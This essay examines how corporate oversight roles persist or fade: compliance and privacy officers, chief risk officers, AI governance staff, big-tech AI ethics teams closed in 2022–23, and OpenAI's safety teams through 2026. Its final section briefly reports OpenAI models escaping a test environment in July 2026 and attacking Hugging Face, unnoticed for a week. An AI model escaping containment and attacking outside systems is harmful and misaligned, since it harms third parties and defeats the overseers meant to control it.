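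The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might be the start of something like INPO, but Trout says it has a very long way to go. Trout thinks insurance could supply the missing pressure, and proposes that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they would own together. The insurer could then inspect all of them and pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though according to the article the company did not pay for the research.

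The nuclear record gives this idea mixed support. Before Three Mile Island, operators already had liability insurance, and since 1975 the law had required them to share the cost of any very large accident, though only after it happened. Neither arrangement led them to inspect one another. They began doing that after Three Mile Island, when they expected the government to step in if they didn't. An AI insurer would also have to price disasters that have never happened, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that the price was too high.

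## Compliance officers, privacy officers and AI governance staff

Nuclear inspectors could embarrass a plant's chief executive partly because they didn't work for that executive. In most companies, the people who watch for trouble are employees. Law has turned such work into a recognized occupation at least twice, first for compliance officers in the United States and later for privacy officers. Managing AI risks may be becoming a third such occupation. If so, companies should find the work harder to drop, judging by equal opportunity specialists, who kept their programs going long after enforcement weakened. But an occupation can grow while doing little to control the danger it was created to address.

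### How a discount on fines created an occupation

In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to make federal sentences more consistent. Senators had complained that companies could treat small fines as a cost of doing business. The commission's guidelines for organizations, which took effect in November 1991, base fines on how serious the crime was and how much the organization was to blame. A company's blame score rises if, for example, its managers tolerated the crime or it obstructed the investigation. The score falls if the company reports the crime and cooperates, or if it already had an effective program to prevent and detect crime.

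*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reports that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced by federal courts over 30 years received the discount for having a compliance program. Nearly 90% of those sentenced had no program, and 70% had fewer than 50 employees. Many companies with good programs may never have reached sentencing because prosecutors spared them. Judges may also have doubted that a program was effective when it had just failed to stop a crime.

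The guidelines had more influence through other authorities, which borrowed their criteria:

- In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations.
- In 1996 a Delaware court held that directors have a duty to make sure their company has adequate systems for reporting problems. Many lawyers took this to mean that directors could be personally liable.
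- In 1999 the Justice Department told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it.
- In 2007 several agencies proposed what became a requirement for federal contractors to have codes of ethics.

For a large company, avoiding a criminal charge can matter far more than reducing a fine. The spread of the criteria also made compliance departments harder to close, because a company that no longer worried about one authority still had to satisfy the others. Similarly, an AI safety practice would be more likely to last if insurers, customers and several regulators all asked for it than if only one statute required it.

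The number of compliance officers in the United States rose from 198,000 in 2011 to 291,000 in 2021, or about 4% a year, according to official figures cited by Grilli and colleagues. The category includes people who check licenses and permits, so not all of them do the work the guidelines encouraged. Compliance officers have their own associations and certificates, and at least 22 accredited law schools offer degrees in the field. Grilli and colleagues call the guidelines a success, but they worked for the commission that wrote them. It is also much easier to show that the occupation grew than that corporate crime fell.

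### Programs that stayed on paper

Many companies had ethics programs by the mid-1990s, but these didn't necessarily affect how people worked. In *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), Weaver, Treviño and Cochran distinguished programs that are part of a company's ordinary operations from those it can easily keep separate. They expected outside pressure to encourage the separate kind and commitment from top managers to encourage both, and their survey and archival data generally supported this.

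The same researchers surveyed the Fortune 500 industrial companies and the 500 largest service companies. They asked who was formally responsible for ethics, how the ethics office was organized, how the company judged its program, and how actively the chief executive encouraged ethical behavior. According to Newswise's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*, 254 companies responded, about a quarter of those surveyed. Of the respondents, 98% had some kind of ethics code, but most of those with formal programs were only "going through the motions". *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* concludes that the vast majority had chosen the cheaper and possibly more symbolic kinds of ethics activity.

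Companies with weak programs were probably less likely to respond, so programs overall may have been weaker than the responses suggest. The link with executive commitment also doesn't prove that commitment led to better programs, since a strong program may attract leaders who care about ethics or make a company's leaders look as though they do.

Legal pressure can keep a compliance office open under a new chief executive who has no interest in it, but it may not keep the office involved in daily decisions.

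### Privacy officers and their legal protection

Privacy officers became common in the United States even though critics called American privacy law weak, incomplete and confusing. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field, to find out what companies did in practice. They later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* (2016), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), they describe scores of interviews with privacy officers, engineers, lawyers, advocates and regulators.

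Bamberger and Mulligan's book *Privacy on the Ground* finds the strongest corporate privacy practices in the United States and Germany, where regulation was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to set up procedures for complying with them and did less to make privacy part of ordinary work. Dobbin and Sutton drew a similar contrast between American and French employment law.

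The comparison covers only five countries, which differ in many other ways. Germany, for instance, already required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, so its law was quite specific about who should do the work. The American interviews covered leaders in the field, whose companies were probably better than average.

Bamberger and Mulligan did this research before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. The GDPR requires public bodies to have a data protection officer. Companies need one if their main business involves monitoring people on a large scale, or handling large amounts of sensitive information such as health records. The officer reports to the highest level of management. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, and may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it.

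This rule protects the officer better than it protects the officer's department. An employer can still cut the budget, leave vacancies open, or dismiss the officer for another reason. In a survey by ISACA (2026), an association that sells professional certificates, the median privacy team shrank from eight people to five in a year, and half of respondents expected a budget cut. But Cisco's *2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study* (2026) found that 43% of organizations had increased privacy spending in the past year and 93% planned to put more resources into privacy and data governance. Cisco surveyed more than 5,200 technology and security staff with privacy duties in 12 markets. It sells security products, so it benefits if companies believe others are spending more. Neither survey shows what happened to the same teams over time.

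### Chief risk officers and risky derivatives

Around 2000, regulators introduced policies to limit risk-taking by banks, and many banks appointed chief risk officers. Banks then greatly increased their holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an interest rate. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that the new officers encouraged this. Ncontracts, a company that sells risk management products, reports in a blog post, *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), that the study covered the 157 largest American banks and that those with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

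Pernell and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that risk officers wanted to earn the best return for a given amount of risk rather than keep risk low. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), an earlier version of the study, says they were trying to secure a role in raising shareholder value. By that standard, a bank well below its permitted level of risk seemed to be wasting an opportunity. In an American Sociological Association release, Pernell says risk officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the limit.

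The second reason is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take risks. Once a bank had appointed someone to oversee risk, its other managers may have become less careful.

A bank that already planned to trade more derivatives might also have hired a chief risk officer to prepare for it, in which case the appointment did not cause the trading. Many policymakers and bank supervisors instead blamed the losses in the 2008 financial crisis on risk managers having too little power to restrain traders. If that explanation is right, giving risk managers more authority should help, but if they were pursuing the wrong goal, it could make things worse.

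Congress made the job of chief risk officer more secure after a financial crisis that people in that job had failed to prevent. According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer. Those with at least $10 billion needed a risk committee on their board.

The same problems could arise with an AI safety officer. An officer who wants influence might promise to help the company release models faster and then start to see any unused margin of safety as waste. Engineers might also worry less about a dangerous result because finding such results is now someone else's job.

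### Who manages AI risk in ordinary companies

Most companies that use AI did not build the underlying models. They worry about problems such as leaking customer data, breaking employment law or relying on a biased hiring tool. The employees who handle these problems usually work in "AI governance". They can stop their employer from using a system, but usually can't stop a developer from releasing it.

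The most detailed figures come from IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. The IAPP sells a certificate in AI governance, and one of the report's authors worked for Credo AI, a company that also does business in AI governance. The survey drew more than 670 responses from 45 countries and territories in spring 2024, so it is rather old. Of the organizations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance. Privacy departments and legal or compliance departments each had primary responsibility for AI governance at 22% of organizations, compared with 17% for IT and 10% for data governance. The privacy figure is probably too high for companies in general, since an association of privacy professionals ran the survey.

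Very few organizations had a separate department for AI governance. Respondents expected to need an average of about 10 people working on it over the next year, and 78% gave a number from 1 to 10. Some would be existing employees who took on AI as an extra duty. Only 8% of organizations were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time, though nearly all respondents said they needed more staff. Almost two-thirds considered their budgets too small, which is often the view of people who run a program.

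About 39% of organizations in the IAPP survey had an AI governance committee. In Cisco's 2026 study, 23% said they lacked one, which suggests rapid growth, though the two surveys sampled different kinds of people. Only 12% of organizations in Cisco's study described their committees as mature and proactive, so companies may have created committees faster than they gave them important decisions to make.

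Two companies in the IAPP report show how AI governance can grow inside an existing department. IBM gave responsibility for AI to its chief privacy office, which it eventually renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the AI governance program continued after the chief technology officer left, but the new leadership gradually moved it from IT to privacy and compliance.

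A legally required host department can protect AI governance from the sudden closure that ended many quality circles, but it can also hide a decline. If a privacy team of eight adds AI to its duties and then loses three people, the company can still say it has an AI governance program. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025), an IAPP survey of more than 600 people, treats AI as one part of a broader field that also includes privacy, cybersecurity and online safety. AI governance may therefore survive mainly as a task within that field.

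Some of the demand may also be fashion. The IAPP, Credo AI and Cisco all gain when managers believe a good company needs an AI governance program. The foreword to the IAPP report says such programs help companies adopt AI with confidence and compete with rivals already using it. That may be true, but like the chief risk officers' case for their own value, it presents caution as a way to do more of the risky activity.

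### The ISO/IEC 42001 standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. CEPA, a think tank, explains that a company following the standard must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private firms audit companies and issue certificates. A second standard, published in 2025, sets requirements for those firms.

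Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained certification for parts of their businesses. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four AI services. A year later, it said the first follow-up audit had found no problems. Yearly audits give a company a reason to keep up its records after its initial enthusiasm fades. However, companies can choose which services the certificate covers.

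Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is probably still uncommon. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), the first to include it, counted more than 3.28 million valid certificates for management standards at the end of 2025. About 2.95 million of these were for the three largest standards, which cover quality, the environment and workplace safety. The remaining 330,000 or so were for all the other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the much older standard for information security.

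The number of certificates could rise quickly if large customers start to demand them from suppliers, as they did with ISO 9001. But the experience of Responsible Care suggests that more certificates would not necessarily make AI safer.

### Is AI governance becoming a profession?

In an established profession such as medicine, people must qualify before they can practice, and they share a code that may require them to refuse an employer's orders. They can also take their skills to another employer, and some have legal protection when they object to their employer's conduct. Of these features, AI governance has made the most progress on mobility between employers.

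Nobody needs a license to run an AI governance program. The IAPP's certificate is voluntary, and an executive at the technology company HCLTech says in the IAPP report that it makes applicants stand out. Because the executive holds the certificate and the IAPP sells it, this is weak evidence of what employers want. Compliance officers generally don't need a license either. The GDPR requires data protection officers to have expert knowledge of the law but doesn't specify an exam.

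AI governance also lacks a shared code that is strongly enforced. ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies a common set of procedures, but it doesn't specify when an individual employee should refuse to approve a system. A certifying body could revoke someone's certificate for misconduct, but that person could still keep their job.

These staff can change employers more easily because much of their work is similar from one company to another. Companies often hire AI governance managers with experience in privacy or another related field, and those managers could presumably go back to it. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), based on responses from more than 1,600 people, was the association's first to include salaries for AI governance, which suggests a separate job market is forming. People who can easily find another job risk less by objecting to a bad decision. But a company may lose a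 practice when the person who ran it leaves, as happened in many of the Indian textile plants.

Protection for dissent is the weakest of the four. The Justice Department wants chief compliance officers to have "true independence, authority, and stature", so a company that sidelines one may look worse to prosecutors. Only data protection officers are explicitly protected from dismissal for doing their job, and only for their data protection work. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies but doesn't require them to appoint an AI officer with similar protection. An AI governance manager who tells a chief executive not to deploy a profitable system therefore usually has only an ordinary employee's protections.

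## AI ethics teams at large technology companies, 2018 to 2023

Around 2018, large technology companies began hiring staff to examine the ethics of AI products. These staff were predecessors of the people who now manage AI risks in ordinary companies. Between September 2022 and March 2023, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Amazon's streaming site Twitch closed or cut some of these ethics teams. Microsoft kept a second office, which wrote rules and reviewed products, and it was still operating in 2026.

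### How public distrust produced the teams

Public trust in technology companies fell sharply in the late 2010s. Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, had allegedly misused the data of millions of Facebook users to try to influence the 2016 American election. Congress called executives to testify, and the Financial Times chose "techlash" as the word that best summed up 2018. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), companies responded by publishing principles on matters such as fairness and transparency, hiring social scientists and engineers to work on them, and releasing tools for checking whether a model treats different groups of people fairly.

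Vanham, Meyer and Murray trace the first "responsible innovation" teams to the Cambridge Analytica scandal (*After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker*, 2022). Companies also hired people to work on election safety, misinformation and extremism (Duffy, *'It's an especially bad time'*). Critics soon accused the companies of "ethics washing", or exaggerating their concern for ethics to protect their reputations.

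The companies adopted similar measures within a few years of one another, as they would if they were following a fashion. But they also faced the same scandals and the same angry legislators, so they could have done this independently.

### Microsoft's two bodies

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, while the ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply them. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* is the main account of what happened to that team. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It created Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harm a product might do. A former member said that people would read the office's principles and not know how they applied to their own work.

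In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other parts of the company, leaving about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision at a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. Montgomery said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because the pressure would remain the same. He also said that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of its work would happen inside product teams. On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

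Microsoft presented its AI ethics layoffs as a reorganization. A spokesperson said in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) that over six years the company had added people to its product teams to make sure the teams followed its AI principles, and that it had also expanded the Office of Responsible AI. In another statement, reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), the company said that hundreds of its employees worked on AI ethics.

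Former members of the team said they had generally tried to support product development, but that leaders lost interest in long-term thinking once Microsoft was trying to ship AI tools before its rivals. They also said the first cut had left too few people to carry out their plans.

One of their last disputes was over Bing Image Creator, which used an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. In a 2022 memo, the team warned that prompts naming an artist could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's own work. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements may be true, since Microsoft could have made changes other than the two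 the team proposed.

The two accounts of the closure can both be true. Microsoft may have put more ethics staff in its product teams and also wanted fewer people in a position to slow those teams down. Counting staff doesn't settle the matter, because someone inside a product team usually answers to a manager with a launch date. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had visited Microsoft some years earlier and believed its interest in ethics was sincere. But she told Meyer that the effort was probably not stable in the long run without the central team.

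The Office of Responsible AI probably outlasted the ethics and society team largely because the two had different jobs. The office set requirements and reviewed sensitive uses of AI, so closing it would have left a gap in the company's procedures. The ethics and society team mostly gave advice, as quality circles had, and product teams could keep working without it. The team also belonged to the AI organization, where executives were under orders to ship quickly.

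### Meta, Twitter and Twitch

Facebook, now Meta, set up a responsible innovation team in 2018 to look for potential harms in new products. Its founder, Margaret Stewart, published a post in 2021 explaining why she was optimistic about the work. A year later, Meta disbanded the team, which had about two dozen members (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public. It said it would reassign most of the members but didn't guarantee all of them new jobs.

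Zvika Krieger, who had led the team, told Vanham and colleagues that once a company starts cutting costs, such teams must show more impact to survive. Krieger pointed out that Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because users don't want to be on a toxic platform. Managers could see how that work protected the product.

At Twitter, the most obvious cause was a change of leader. Elon Musk took over in late October 2022, and within a week the company had eliminated its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. Gizmodo based its report on posts by about half a dozen team members. Bove reports that the team had expected this and rushed to publish months of research before Musk took control. Some of its unfinished work was on political bias, and former employees thought it could have helped platforms avoid unfairly penalizing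 particular viewpoints. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, said that people mistook such work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023).

Twitch cut its ethical AI staff in March 2023. According to a Financial Times article reposted by Creatori di Futuro, it made every team working on AI products accountable for bias instead. Research on corporate diversity programs suggests this approach may be less effective, since it found the broadest gains where a particular person or group was responsible for progress.

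Google's case is less clear. After two prominent ethics researchers left, the company restructured its responsible AI work in early 2021 under the engineer Marian Croak, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Google had cut some responsible AI jobs. Google told Bove that the report was inaccurate and that the company was still investing in those teams.

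Large technology companies laid off dozens of ethics staff, among tens of thousands of workers overall, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, which cites the Financial Times. These reports can't be used to calculate the yearly rate at which companies dropped their ethics teams, because they list companies that made cuts and don't count the teams that survived.

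### Three barriers to the work

Ali and colleagues studied what the job had been like before and during the cuts. In 2022 they observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and online seminars and interviewed 25 people. Most of the interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed to talk about obstacles may have been unusually frustrated, or freer to speak because they had already left.

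Most of them said that colleagues liked the idea of their work. They ran into trouble when they wanted something to change, for three main reasons:

- **Launches came first.** Product managers controlled budgets and schedules, and often consulted ethics staff only after a model was finished. By then a serious fix would have delayed the release.
- **Ethics was hard to measure.** Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users. One intern's job was to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it, and he never saw any proof that strong. Engineers who received a fairness tool asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer.
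- **Companies kept reorganizing.** Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they depended on colleagues who trusted them. Each reorganization broke up some of those relationships. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

A reorganization can therefore disrupt a practice even if nobody leaves the company, much as a new plant manager did in the Indian textile firms.

The companies' published principles often had little connection to daily work, a gap that Ali and colleagues call decoupling. Some staff did get products changed, so bad faith doesn't fully explain the gap, but their success depended on whom they knew and how persuasive they were. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help product teams build something better. Another left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to have to report a problem just before a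 launch and had no protection if he did.

The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Ten acquaintances are not a representative sample, but a team unknown to product managers is unlikely to have many defenders when budgets shrink.

### What ethics staff achieved

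*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) gives a somewhat more hopeful picture. It draws on interviews with 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023, while the layoffs were continuing. Several participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work.

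At the better-organized companies, ethics work that had depended on personal favors became standard procedure. Reviews of new products were optional at first, and ethics staff had to chase teams to take part. With support from senior leaders, the reviews later became compulsory, alongside existing checks on privacy, security and accessibility. Product teams had to document a system's risks and performance, and reviewers could require some changes before release. Ethics staff also added measures of fairness and harmful content to the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product, so engineers saw them next to the business figures without having to ask.

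Procedures and tools like these are more likely than advice to outlast the people who created them, but Ahlawat and colleagues didn't check later whether they had lasted.

The participants had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One said that getting people to act on a fairness measure was a separate problem from getting it included. The Indian plants, too, kept recording defects more consistently than they kept acting on the records. Even a company with well-defined release procedures gave one ethics team three months before a major launch and told it that its findings wouldn't matter.

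Legal risk was the most effective argument. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives. Staff could also get changes made by presenting a problem as poor product quality, or by waiting for a public relations crisis. The memo on Bing Image Creator had similarly warned of damage to Microsoft's brand.

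These arguments worked only for some problems. A manager who worked on fairness said there was virtually no way to get a fix approved if it hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version a company can release. Some participants said that legal compliance had taken time away from other work, such as explaining AI decisions to the people they affected.

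### Was it a fashion?

Fashion explains the closures poorly, because public concern about AI was growing when companies closed the teams. In March 2023, when Microsoft and Twitch made their cuts, prominent technologists signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Musk was one of them, though Twitter had eliminated its ethics team less than five months earlier.

The companies were cutting costs, but closing these teams saved very little. Microsoft was laying off about 10,000 people, and according to Information Age, its ethics and society team had fewer than 10 members, less than 0.1% of that total. Companies seem to have cut many kinds of work that didn't contribute directly to a product, not only ethics. Meta's layoffs of 11,000 people, 13% of its workforce, included a 50-person team that did technical research on machine learning, according to VentureBeat.

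Still, a 13% cut would have removed only about three people from a team of two dozen, and Meta had already disbanded its whole responsible innovation team. Twitter cut about half its staff but all of its ethics team. This suggests that companies considered these teams easier to do without than most, although a team that lost one or two people would probably not have made the news.

Competition best explains Microsoft's cuts to its AI ethics team. Montgomery gave it as the reason in a meeting he presumably didn't expect to become public. Microsoft also told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue. A delayed launch could therefore have cost Microsoft far more than the team's seven salaries.

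The race to release generative AI, which produces text and images, explains less about the cuts at other companies. The race intensified after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Meta and Twitter had already closed their teams by then, so falling revenue at Meta and a new owner at Twitter are better explanations. Microsoft had also made its larger cut by then, but it was already preparing products based on OpenAI's models.

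The companies may also have learned that central teams worked badly. Meta (2022) said in June that its central AI organization had found it hard to integrate its work as deeply as it hoped. The company gave product groups ownership of AI systems and moved its separate Responsible AI organization into a team called Social Impact. The interviews by Ali and colleagues support part of this reasoning, since advisers outside the product teams struggled to be heard. But the companies' public statements gave no evidence that staff inside product teams, who would face the same launch dates, would do better.

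Microsoft, Meta and Twitch all gave product teams more responsibility. This shift may itself have been a management fashion, or just a convenient explanation for closing a team. The same question applies to OpenAI, which later closed safety teams too.

### What remains in 2026

Microsoft's program is now larger and more formal than it was when the ethics and society team closed. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025), which Natasha Crampton signed as chief responsible AI officer, introduced the company's second annual account of the work, and a third followed in 2026. The company still has its AI principles and its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook it first wrote in 2019 and recently redesigned. Staff called responsible AI champions work within product groups, which partly supports what Microsoft said in 2023 about moving the work there.

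According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), staff have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 under the company's review program for sensitive uses, such as systems that affect access to health care or could cause serious injury. More than 450 of these came in the year to June 2026, compared with an average of fewer than 250 a year before that. In the same year, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The growth shows that the reviews continued, but Microsoft was also releasing far more AI. The totals don't show how often a review stopped or changed a product.

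Kevin Scott co-leads the council of senior executives that oversees the program. In 2022, Montgomery cited pressure from Scott to ship quickly. Scott is a powerful sponsor for the program, but he also has a strong interest in releasing products.

The fates of the main bodies differed, and relabeling played little part.

| Body | What the company did | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Kept and expanded it | Entrenched |
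| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Moved most staff, then closed it | Abandoned, with some work absorbed by product teams |
| Meta's responsible innovation team | Closed it and reassigned most staff | Abandoned, perhaps partly absorbed |
| Meta's Responsible AI organization | Moved it into another team in 2022 | Absorbed, at least at first |
| Twitter's ethics team | Closed it | Abandoned |
| Twitch's ethical AI staff | Cut them and made all AI product teams accountable for bias | Abandoned, or absorbed on paper |

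This section follows only Microsoft's record to 2026, so its experience can't represent the other companies. Microsoft also had unusually good reasons to keep a review office, because it sells AI to hospitals, banks and other customers who want assurance that it is safe. Regulation has since become another reason, and Microsoft says it analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while redesigning its rulebook. But few laws dealt specifically with AI in March 2023, so existing legal duties can't fully explain why the office survived that year.

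Microsoft still uses the phrase "responsible AI", but it now covers much more. The company's rules address AI agents that act on a user's behalf, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the risk of losing control of a system. UW Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026) profiles Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, whose concerns include biological weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft still tests whether its systems represent people fairly, but this and other older concerns now compete for staff and attention with dangers that governments take more seriously. Equal opportunity specialists similarly preserved their field while changing much of its content.

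## Safety teams at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft's review office probably outlasted its ethics team because the company's procedures depended on the office. OpenAI has kept few of its safety teams for long, closing three between May 2024 and early 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed a fourth in July 2026, which the company denies. Yet in August and September 2026 OpenAI delayed one of its most capable models over safety concerns and shelved another, so it could evidently still hold a model back after closing teams.

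### Superalignment

OpenAI created the superalignment team in 2023 under its cofounder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems smarter than humans, meaning how to make them behave as people intend. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, a large share for a company whose main expense is computing.

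In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever largely disappeared from view and announced his departure the following May. Leike resigned days later, saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. The company dissolved the team and folded its work into wider research.

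Leike also said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise, and the executives who controlled the computing power also needed it to train products.

Fortune (2024) named eight others who had left by August 2024 after working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Some of the expertise that OpenAI lost stayed in the industry. The cofounder John Schulman, one of the eight, joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

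### AGI readiness and mission alignment

The AGI readiness team advised on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported in October 2024 that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. OpenAI broke up the team at the same time. Its economists went to work for the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined other teams.

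Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, but left mainly to publish more freely, and OpenAI offered to support the work. A colleague who had worked on AI policy with Brundage resigned soon afterward, citing Brundage's departure and the end of the team. Closing a team can therefore cause turnover as well as result from it.

Some of Brundage's projects went to the mission alignment team, which Altman had announced on September 25, 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". He resigned that July. Seven people could not have replaced the superalignment team's research, and promoting a mission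 is a much vaguer job than solving a technical problem, although Gizmodo describes mission alignment as the apparent successor to superalignment.

### Who ran preparedness

OpenAI announced its preparedness team in the fall of 2023, shortly before an international AI safety summit in the United Kingdom. It said the team would lead work on its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety framework published that December and since revised. The work included testing whether models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

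| Period | Who led the work | What the leader did next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Moved to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Became an intern on a health care team |
| Spring 2025 to early 2026 | Several teams, with a committee under Sandhini Agarwal handling governance | Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026 |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic | Moved to research on AI that improves itself |
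| Since July 2026 | Separate leads for each subject, under Saachi Jain | |

OpenAI did not publicly announce the first two changes at the time. A former senior employee later said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with real power. If that is right, the power belonged more to Mądry than to the job, and OpenAI could weaken the team by reassigning one person.

The table also shows OpenAI reversing its approach to preparedness. It spread the work across several teams in 2025, hired a dedicated head in February 2026, and spread the work out again about five months later.

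### The merger with research and the August dispute

The head of safety systems had a broader job than the head of preparedness, covering model alignment as well as tests for dangerous abilities. Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng in the position in 2024. In July 2026 Heidecke left after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams, and Jain became interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

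Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes Chen's memo to staff, in which he wrote that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. Chen may have wanted safety staff close enough to the researchers to keep up. The memo also shows how much schedule pressure those staff would be under.

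In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. The Next Web added this denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

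The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. They disagree about whether people spread across teams in this way still count as a team. The tasks continued and apparently nobody lost a job, but Scandinaro moved to a narrower subject and no longer oversaw all the risks.

Even before the reorganization, Preparedness staff had no formal power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The reorganization may have removed the one group whose job was to look at all the catastrophic risks together, but it did not remove a veto. "Absorbed" describes the change better than "abandoned", unless the subject leads later lose staff or influence.

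### What OpenAI could still stop

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI learned of the attack a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

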